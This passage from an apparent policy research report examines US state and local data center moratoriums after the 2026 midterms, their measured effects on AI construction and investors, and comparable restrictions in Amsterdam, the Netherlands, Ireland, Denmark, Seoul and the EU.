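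Some Republicans have moved away from him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium in August.

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, but they can't override a veto on their own. That takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A national moratorium would fall far short, since Data Center Watch counted only 61 winning candidates who supported a ban or moratorium of any kind. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate unless its rules change.

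A law requiring large data centers to pay their own grid costs has better prospects. Many Republicans campaigned on protecting ratepayers, and Trump would find it awkward to veto a law that holds companies to a promise his White House announced. Its sponsors could attach it to a spending bill that he needs to sign. House committees can hold hearings and demand documents without his consent. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has supported a moratorium and would normally be next in line to chair the committee.

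Trump will need Democratic votes for any law that overrides state limits on data centers. The two parties are unlikely to agree on one, so states will probably keep most of their present powers until at least January 2029. The main uncertainty is whether the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) will claim more authority over large electricity loads, which it could do without a vote in Congress. In June, it declined to settle how far that authority extends.

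## What have the limits done to companies and to AI construction?

By the fall of 2026, local moratoriums had delayed only a small share of the data center capacity planned in the US. State pauses could delay much more, but they are only a few months old, and nearly all the large figures for their effects are forecasts.

### Projects delayed or canceled so far

Researchers disagree widely about how many projects have stalled or failed. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers two years of opposition by residents and activist groups. Korolov's *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch found a much larger total for the first quarter of 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a count by the research firm Sightline Climate,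 and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports one by SemiAnalysis.

| Who counted | Period | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years, in its first report | $18 billion of projects blocked, $46 billion delayed | Local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed, worth about $130 billion | Local opposition |
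| Sightline Climate | Up to February 2026 | Nine projects canceled | Not limited to opposition; power is still a constraint |
| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | Three projects likely delayed, about 2.3 of 21 GW in areas with a moratorium | Local moratoriums only |

Much of the gap comes from what each group counts. A project that lost a rezoning vote in a town without a moratorium could be in Data Center Watch's total but not in SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis looked only at places with moratoriums, and found that most of the moratoriums didn't cover the project's site, didn't block a permit the project still needed, or would end before the developer needed the permit. It left out the Texas permit pause, and its method can't detect projects that developers never proposed because a town had banned data centers.

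The share of restricted capacity facing delay may be growing. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts under local restrictions faced delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). That is about 8 percent, compared with 11 percent in October.

Dollar totals are harder to interpret because they add up announced prices. Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI complex in New Mexico, has an announced price of $165 billion, so one project of that size would more than double Data Center Watch's total for the first quarter. A project that failed while facing opposition may also have lacked a customer or a loan.

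Sightline's data led to a claim in the spring that half of the US data center capacity due in 2026 would be late or never open. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to an estimate that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected that year were under construction, and argues that Sightline's list leans toward large, speculative announcements. For example, one developer had promised a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts running in 2026, but satellite images showed no work at the site.

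Other delays had ordinary causes. The first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data center for the company Nebius were supposed to take four months to build but took ten or eleven, partly because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building.

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and technology companies, and it leaves out projects it considers unlikely. Omitting them can make limits look less harmful than they are. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Maine, whose governor vetoed a moratorium, had less than 5 megawatts planned. That figure evidently excludes the data center in Jay, which needed an exemption from a bill that covered only sites of 20 megawatts or more.

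### Why Project Jupiter is late

In June, SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for Project Jupiter's first power from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe the problems behind the delay.

Oracle's partners planned to power the campus with two on-site gas plants. They asked for permits that capped each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the threshold for the stricter federal permit. New Mexico's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. It received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months.

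In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbines and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the site needed a new pipeline. The State Land Office had refused to let it cross state land. Staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator, then objected that the pipeline lacked a historic preservation clearance, and in May the agency opened a full review.

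None of these delays required a moratorium. Opponents added months to the process, but the pipeline is the longest delay, and Oracle might have avoided some of the trouble with a design further from a legal limit. Any count that attributes this project's delays to a single cause will be partly wrong.

### What investors expect

Two days after the election, Reuters' *Factbox-Companies most exposed to potential US data-center curbs after blue sweep* (2026) collected analysts' views on which companies had the most to lose. These are opinions about future business, written for investors.

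| Analysts | Companies they consider exposed | Type of business |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Cipher Digital, MARA Holdings, SEI, Galaxy Digital | Data center developers with the most exposure to Texas |
| Morgan Stanley | Innio | Gas engines |
| J.P. Morgan | Vistra, NRG Energy, Constellation Energy, Talen Energy | Electricity generation |
| Baird | Oracle, CoreWeave | Renting out AI computing |

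Bickerton credits the list of power companies to Morgan Stanley, but Reuters attributes it to J.P. Morgan.

Baird's analysts thought the "recent underperformance" of companies like CoreWeave already reflected much, but not all, of the risk. Their assessment does not show how far the shares had lagged or how much the election contributed. Investors were also worried about how much the industry was spending.

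Some large companies could benefit from the limits. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have sites in many places, and analysts told Reuters that a slowdown in construction could ease pressure on their cash flow and raise the value of the capacity they already own or lease. J.P. Morgan expects projects that are already approved to have a significant advantage because new ones will face more obstacles.

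Most of these judgments assumed that the Texas permit pause would continue. *得州数据中心审批冻结一延再延，华尔街机构警告* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 财联社, says a Wells Fargo analyst said on November 6 that, because of the election, the pause was now waiting for legislation instead of an audit. Governor Abbott ended the pause a week later. The approval of OpenAI's 620-engine plant suggests that Morgan Stanley's worry about slower orders for gas engines may have been premature.

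Lenders could matter more than shareholders, since few developers can build without borrowing. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Texas Blue Wave Could Stall AI Data Center* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that banks were already becoming pickier about data center projects. A bank that doubts a project will get its permit may refuse a loan even if no state imposes a pause.

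### How companies have responded

Companies can adapt to conditions on data centers much more easily than to a pause on permits. If a state requires a developer to pay for a substation or use less water, the developer can spend the money and keep building. For this reason, Barkin and colleagues worried much less before the election about candidates who wanted conditions than about those who wanted a pause.

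Companies had already accepted some of the likely conditions, for example by promising the White House that they would pay for power infrastructure. Barkin and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud division and Google have begun to drop nondisclosure agreements. They also report that developers have started offering credits on household electricity bills, although the example they cite is in Australia.

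The industry also sought to shape the new rules. On November 5, OpenAI published commitments to the communities where it builds, ABC News reports. The next day, Euronews' *Big tech and green groups meet* (2026) reported that some of the largest technology companies were working with environmental groups on concerns about data centers' effects on communities. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *What's Next For Data Centers After Midterm Setbacks?* expected slower development but also deals that could benefit communities more.

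These promises protect a town better when they are in a contract, because a company can revise a public list of commitments whenever it likes. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated contractual limits on noise and water along with its $20 million. A large-load tariff binds a company even if it has made no promises.

Generating power on site is a more expensive response. By September, SemiAnalysis was tracking 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. On-site gas plants don't have to wait for a grid connection, but they are still subject to a pause on air permits like Abbott's.

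Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, backs a "conditional moratorium" until data centers meet several requirements, including bringing their own energy, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). This may be awkward for developers, because one that chose gas to meet the energy requirement would then need an air permit from her administration's environment agency.

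Political spending has had less obvious results. Elon Musk, whose AI company was looking at sites for a large data center in Texas, spent at least $474 million backing Republicans in the midterms, Bickerton reports. Musk has many other political interests, so this can't be treated as data center money. Most of his Texas spending supported a Senate candidate who lost.

### Would state limits slow AI?

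Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. By Thomas's count, these states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41 percent of the national total. Texas alone has 88.4 gigawatts.

Higher figures come from looser definitions. *AI Data Center Boom Set for Upheaval After US Election Rout* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, 2026) reports that half of proposed additions could face stricter scrutiny, but it includes Pennsylvania, whose governor wants limits without a pause. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts face "new risk" after the election. The highest share comes from *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (Rystad Energy, 2026), which includes every state that will have a Democratic governor.

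Announced projects are a poor measure of future computing power, though. Developers have announced 300 gigawatts of data centers for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad, an energy research firm, expects only 121 gigawatts to open in those years. It estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or 2.5 percent of what it expects to open.

The estimate is so low because a pause on new approvals doesn't stop projects that are already approved. Suppose a state approves one data center a month, and each takes 18 months to build. In January 2027 the state stops approving sites for eight months. The sites it approved in 2026 keep opening until June 2028, so the pause has no visible effect for the first year and a half. Then no site opens until March 2029. If the state clears its backlog as soon as the pause ends, all eight delayed sites could open that month, putting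 the state back on its original schedule.

Barkin and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states in 2027 is already under construction. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) found more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage across 40 campuses, most of which already have cooling and electrical equipment in place. But most of the 62.2 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028 hasn't been started, and close to 30 percent of that is in Texas.

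That makes about 18 gigawatts due to open in Texas in 2028. If all of those sites slipped by nine months, roughly 14 gigawatts would open in 2029 instead. But Rystad estimates that only 16 percent of the capacity it expects nationally still needs approval. If the same is true in Texas, only about 2 gigawatts would slip to 2029. How much capacity is delayed therefore depends mostly on how many developers get their permits before Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office.

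Earlier forecasts were much more alarming. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports that in August the research group BloombergNEF warned that Abbott's audit of grid connections could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF considered 20 percent of the US pipeline at risk, and more the longer the pause lasted. BloombergNEF was estimating what an open-ended pause could affect, while Rystad's forecast was for a pause with an end date, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

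A pause late in the process, such as ERCOT's hold on 17 Texas projects, can hurt much sooner, because a finished building without electricity adds no computing power.

Whether a delayed site slows AI also depends on whether power or chips are scarcer. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Morgan Stanley projects US data centers will be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028. If so, companies may have no other site with enough power for the chips meant for a delayed one. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think chips could become scarcer than power. A company could then install the same chips at another site and lose little.

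A delay at one site can also be a serious loss for a single company. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas campus planned at 6,400 megawatts, is meant mostly for Anthropic. A year's delay there would barely change the country's computing capacity by 2030, but it could matter a great deal to Anthropic.

### Can developers move to another state?

A developer that a town turns away can often stay with the same utility and keep its tax exemption. If it leaves the state, it may have to join a new grid queue and deal with agencies it doesn't know. A developer leaving Texas would also lose its place in ERCOT's Batch Zero study.

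Moving also takes a long time. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center, so a developer that starts again elsewhere to avoid a one-year pause could easily finish later than if it had waited. The companies best able to avoid a pause are those that already have sites in several states, because they can build at their other sites first.

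There is little evidence so far that state pauses have pushed projects across state lines. Data Center Watch's totals don't show where developers went after a project failed. New York's pause, the oldest, began only in July, and the state is a fairly small market. Kentucky's new projects followed a tax exemption, which shows that developers respond to state policy but not that they are leaving states because of a pause.

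Companies would still have places to build. Besides the nine states with a pause imposed or promised, Thomas counts another 18 percent of planned capacity in states where the winning candidate wants to change tax breaks or other rules. The remaining 41 percent or so is in states with neither a pause nor a winning candidate who wants such changes.

Moving abroad would be harder. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add about 50 gigawatts in 2027, about 38 of them in the United States. That leaves about 12 gigawatts for all other countries combined, less than the firm expects from Texas alone in 2028.

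## How do other countries restrict data centers?

Several other countries also limit data centers, and some started years before New York did. In July 2026, a running Reuters survey of these limits listed Amsterdam, the Netherlands as a whole and Dublin, according to Aaj TV's *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom* (2026). By August it had added Denmark and Australia, according to Allwork.Space's *Governments Around The World Are Putting the Brakes On New Data Centers* (2026). Official documents and later reports differ from the survey on some details.

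| Place | Reuters' description | Correction or update |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | The city barred new data centers and expansions in April 2025 | The council adopted the ban in June 2025, with a size threshold and exemptions |
| Netherlands | A 2022 ban limits hyperscale sites to two locations | The 2022 rule was temporary; the permanent one dates from January 2024 |
| Dublin | The grid operator blocked new connections from 2021 to December 2025 | The energy regulator wrote the rules that the operator applied |
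| Denmark | A draft bill would put new data centers last in line for the grid | Denmark had passed an emergency law by October |
| Australia | The government plans a law on location, power and water | Still a plan |

### Amsterdam's pause and the rules that followed

Amsterdam is one of Europe's main hubs for internet traffic, and its region has about 71 percent of the data center floor space in the Netherlands. In July 2019, the city and neighboring Haarlemmermeer suspended new data center developments until 2020, according to Linesight (2019), a construction consultancy.

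The city used the time to write rules, as most American towns do. It published a draft in July 2020. Computable (2020), a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the city didn't dare stop construction completely because months of working from home had shown how much people relied on the internet.

Amsterdam's council adopted the rules that December. Developers could build in four existing clusters if they used energy and water efficiently and made their waste heat available. Together, the clusters could add at most 67 megawatts of connection capacity a year, or 670 by 2030. The council had chosen the lowest growth option it was offered, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2026), the city government's policy document.

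The limit was still generous. In 2024 the city's data centers had contracts for about 150 megawatts in total, up from 60 in 2010, and the rules allowed growth of more than four times that amount. The comparison is rough because a site's connection can be larger than its contracted capacity.

The grid ran out of capacity long before developers reached the limit. In October 2023, TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, announced that its network in the province of North Holland was full. In principle, no large customer there can get a new or bigger connection until about 2032. Unused reservations are part of the reason for the shortage. Amsterdam's data centers had contracts for 150 megawatts in 2024 but never drew more than about 100 at once. Operators keep the spare capacity so they can add servers and cover surges in demand, but the grid company has to hold it for them.

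A ban can be useful even when nobody can get a grid connection, because a data center that joins the queue now could take capacity that the city wants for housing later. The city also calculated that limiting data centers would avoid the need for three new substations, which would take up at least 21,000 square meters of land. The national regulator lets grid companies move housing, schools, health care and emergency services up the queue, but the city doesn't run the queue, so zoning is its main way of keeping data centers out of it.

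### Amsterdam's current ban

In November 2023, Amsterdam's city council stopped data center expansions and put applications for new data centers on hold citywide (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters*, 2023). The city executive published a draft ban on December 28 and sent the council a final version on April 15, 2025, which is probably why Reuters dates the ban to April. The council adopted it on June 12 (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Vaststellen van het bestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam en de beleidsregels Vestigingsbeleid Datacenters*, 2025). It took effect after the deadline for appeals on July 31, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

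The city calls the policy "no, unless." It bans new data centers and expansions with more than 2,000 square meters of floor space and a connection of more than 5 megavolt-amperes, which is roughly 5 megawatts. The city judges smaller sites case by case. A developer can ask for an exception to the ban in two situations:

- The site is in one of the four clusters, and the developer applied or began talks with the city before December 28, 2023.
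- The site is in the industrial area of Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022. No cutoff date applies there.

In both cases, the project must also meet the city's sustainability conditions and the rules of the province and the national government.

The cutoff is the day the city published the draft, seven weeks after the freeze began, so developers had little chance to rush in applications. The current policy runs until 2030, but data centers may have to wait longer. Alderman Zita Pels, a member of the city executive, wrote that the city could reconsider making room for them from 2035, Computable reports.

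### Construction after the restrictions

Dutch data centers kept growing through the 2019 pause. The city's policy document gives their total floor space for the whole country:

| Year | Floor space (square meters) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 506,000 | – |
| 2019 | 571,000 | 13% |
| 2020 | 650,000 | 14% |
| 2021 | 713,000 | 10% |
| 2022 | 762,000 | 7% |
| 2023 | 792,000 | 4% |

Growth was fastest in 2020, probably because developers were finishing buildings approved before the pause. The later slowdown could be a delayed effect of the pause and the new rules, but the shortage of grid capacity could also explain it. According to answers the city gave in 2022, developers had brought it no plans since the 2020 rules other than those it already knew about.

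The current ban has let through at least one very large project. In July 2026, the American company Equinix got a building permit for four 60-meter towers in the Amstel III cluster, because its plans predated the ban. NL Times' *Construction permit granted for massive data center in Amsterdam Zuidoost* (2026) reports that the campus will need 80 megawatts and about 779 million kilowatt-hours a year, nearly as much as all of Amsterdam's households. (One of these figures must be off, since 80 megawatts around the clock comes to only 701 million.)

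Equinix is building only one of its four towers for now, which will run on capacity it requested years ago from Liander, the local grid company. The other three have to wait for TenneT's new substations, which may not be ready until 2036. The ban exempted the project, but the grid shortage is delaying most of it. The grid around Amstel III also can't supply the 5,500 to 8,000 homes planned there.

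More than 500 people have joined a campaign against the Equinix data center project in Amsterdam. The city says it would face legal action and penalties if it revoked the permit (Darroch, 2026, *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre*).

### The province and the national government

Amsterdam's ban is the strictest of three sets of Dutch rules, and a project has to satisfy all of them.

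| Who decided | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| City of Amsterdam | 2023 freeze; ban adopted June 2025 | Almost no new data centers or expansions above the threshold |
| Province of North Holland | 2022 strategy; binding rules since January 2024 | New data centers only on business parks in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon |
| National government | Temporary rule in February 2022; permanent since January 2024 | No new hyperscale sites outside parts of Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland |

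The temporary national rule was supposed to last nine months while the government prepared a permanent one, according to DLA Piper (2022). The permanent rule defines a hyperscale data center as one that covers more than 10 hectares and has a 70-megawatt connection. It exempts sites that already existed or had permission, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The national rule applies only to sites that exceed both limits, so it can miss large data centers in a city where developers build upward. The Equinix campus has an 80-megawatt connection, but Darroch gives its size as 24,000 square meters, or 2.4 hectares, so the rule shouldn't apply to it. In January 2026, Microsoft won approval for a three-tower project in which each tower is below the threshold, according to the Reuters survey. New York's order closes this loophole by counting adjoining sites as one. In June, activists occupied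 the construction site of a Microsoft hyperscale data center in Amsterdam (Monterie, 2026, *Bouw Amsterdams Microsoft-datacenter verstoord*).

The national government has also stopped a data center that a town wanted. In December 2021, the council of Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, voted to let Meta, Facebook's parent company, build a huge campus. The national government owned part of the land, and the project collapsed after lawmakers opposed the sale, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

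Some local governments are looking for ways around the limits. The province allows new data centers in only three municipalities, and Uithoorn, south of Amsterdam, isn't one of them. In July 2026, Uithoorn signed an agreement with the developer Switch Datacenters, dozens of greenhouse growers and Liander, as a first step toward building one anyway (Van der Beek (2026), in *Switch Datacenters omzeilt bouwstop via vergroeningsplan*). The growers could presumably use the waste heat.

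### Ireland

From 2021, Ireland's national grid operator, EirGrid, effectively refused to connect new data centers around Dublin, after warnings that data centers were straining the grid. Ireland never banned their construction, so a developer could still get planning permission, but not the electricity to run the building. This de facto moratorium lasted about four years.

EirGrid was applying criteria from the national energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities. In November 2021, the commission told grid companies to consider whether a data center would be in an area already short of power, whether it would bring its own generation and whether it could cut its demand on request. Dublin was short of power because most of the country's data centers were already there.

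In 2022, councillors in South Dublin, the county with Ireland's largest cluster of data centers, voted to ban new ones in their development plan. The national planning minister ordered them to reverse the decision. For the next three years, new data centers were legal in South Dublin but had little chance of getting a grid connection.

In December 2025, the commission replaced the freeze with a rule that new data centers must provide their own power. Reuters describes this as on-site generation, but the commission also accepts nearby power plants or batteries. A developer that wants a 100-megawatt connection has to provide about 100 megawatts of generation or storage that can supply the grid when power is scarce. On the worst winter evening, the data center should therefore add little or nothing to the demand that other power stations have to meet.

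The rule protects the grid better than a promise to pay for power lines would, but it could lead to more gas plants near people's homes, as could the GRID Act in the US Congress. The commission also requires new data centers to match most of their annual electricity use with new renewable power in Ireland, which addresses carbon emissions more than local pollution.

Ireland's data centers used more electricity every year during the freeze. Their share of the country's total rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 23 percent in 2025, when they used almost as much as all its homes, according to Tech Brew and Ireland's statistics office. Companies that already had connection agreements could keep opening buildings and filling them with servers. The freeze may have begun to slow the growth later, since the share rose by 4 percentage points in 2022 but only about 1 point a year in 2024 and 2025.

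### Denmark and Seoul

In Denmark, parties with 80 percent of the seats in parliament agreed that households, health care, industry, transport and renewable energy projects should all get grid connections before new data centers. By October, the country had passed an emergency law that allows this, according to 财联社's *AI数据中心建设加速之际 地方阻力从美国蔓延至欧洲和亚洲* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

Being last in the queue for a grid connection doesn't affect a developer if the grid has room for everybody. If the grid is full, a data center could wait indefinitely, because new heat pumps and factories keep joining ahead of it. The government also doesn't have to decide how long a pause should last, since the restriction eases automatically when capacity returns.

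Residents of Geumcheon, a district in southwest Seoul, have protested against a data center near their homes. In July 2026, district officials announced a plan to require developers to get consent from most residents within 200 meters of a site. In a city as dense as Seoul, that might be a few thousand people. A month earlier, South Korea's national government had named AI data centers as one of its three main investment projects, so it may not welcome a rule that lets one neighborhood refuse them.

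### The EU's energy and water labels

In September 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented sustainability rules for data centers. According to Euronews' *EU moves to curb energy and water for data centres* (2026), the rules are meant to monitor energy and water use, and minimum performance rules won't come before 2027. The plan would give a label to data centers of 500 kilowatts or more, which EU law already requires to report their energy and water use.

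This kind of label can help a customer choose between two data centers, or help a council see whether a developer's plans are efficient, but it doesn't limit a site's total power use. A 10-megawatt data center that needs another 5 megawatts for cooling and other equipment is inefficient. A 500-megawatt one that needs another 50 is very efficient, but uses about 37 times as much electricity.

The labels also don't decide where companies can build or who gets a grid connection. The EU would find it hard to write such rules, because its treaties generally require all member governments to agree on environmental measures that affect town planning or land use. The EU also doesn't seem to want fewer data centers. Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026) reports that Europe plans to triple its capacity within seven years.

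Separately, 40 mayors signed a pact on data centers in June 2026. The pact may help them bargain with companies, but it gives them no new legal powers.

### Who makes the binding decision?

In Ireland, national bodies made the binding decision because they controlled the grid connections that developers needed most. One operator runs the whole transmission system under one regulator, so the operator could refuse every new data center in Dublin without asking a local council. In the Netherlands, the city, the province and the national government can each reject a project, and a lack of capacity on TenneT's grid can delay even a project that all three accept.

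American towns probably matter more because grid capacity differs so much from place to place and utilities rarely refuse a customer outright. American counties also have more reason to approve data centers than Dutch municipalities do, because the counties collect property tax from them, while Dutch municipalities get most of their money from the national government.

Local resistance is growing in Europe too. European authorities rejected or restricted more than 70 data center projects between January and April 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (财联社). It also cites an estimate by the consultancy STL Partners that public opposition has delayed or canceled about $42 billion of investment in Europe, compared with $77 billion in the United States.

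The Netherlands has about 18 million people and Ireland between 5 and 6 million, so their national governments are most comparable to American state governments. But few states other than Texas could copy Ireland's freeze, because most don't control their own grids.
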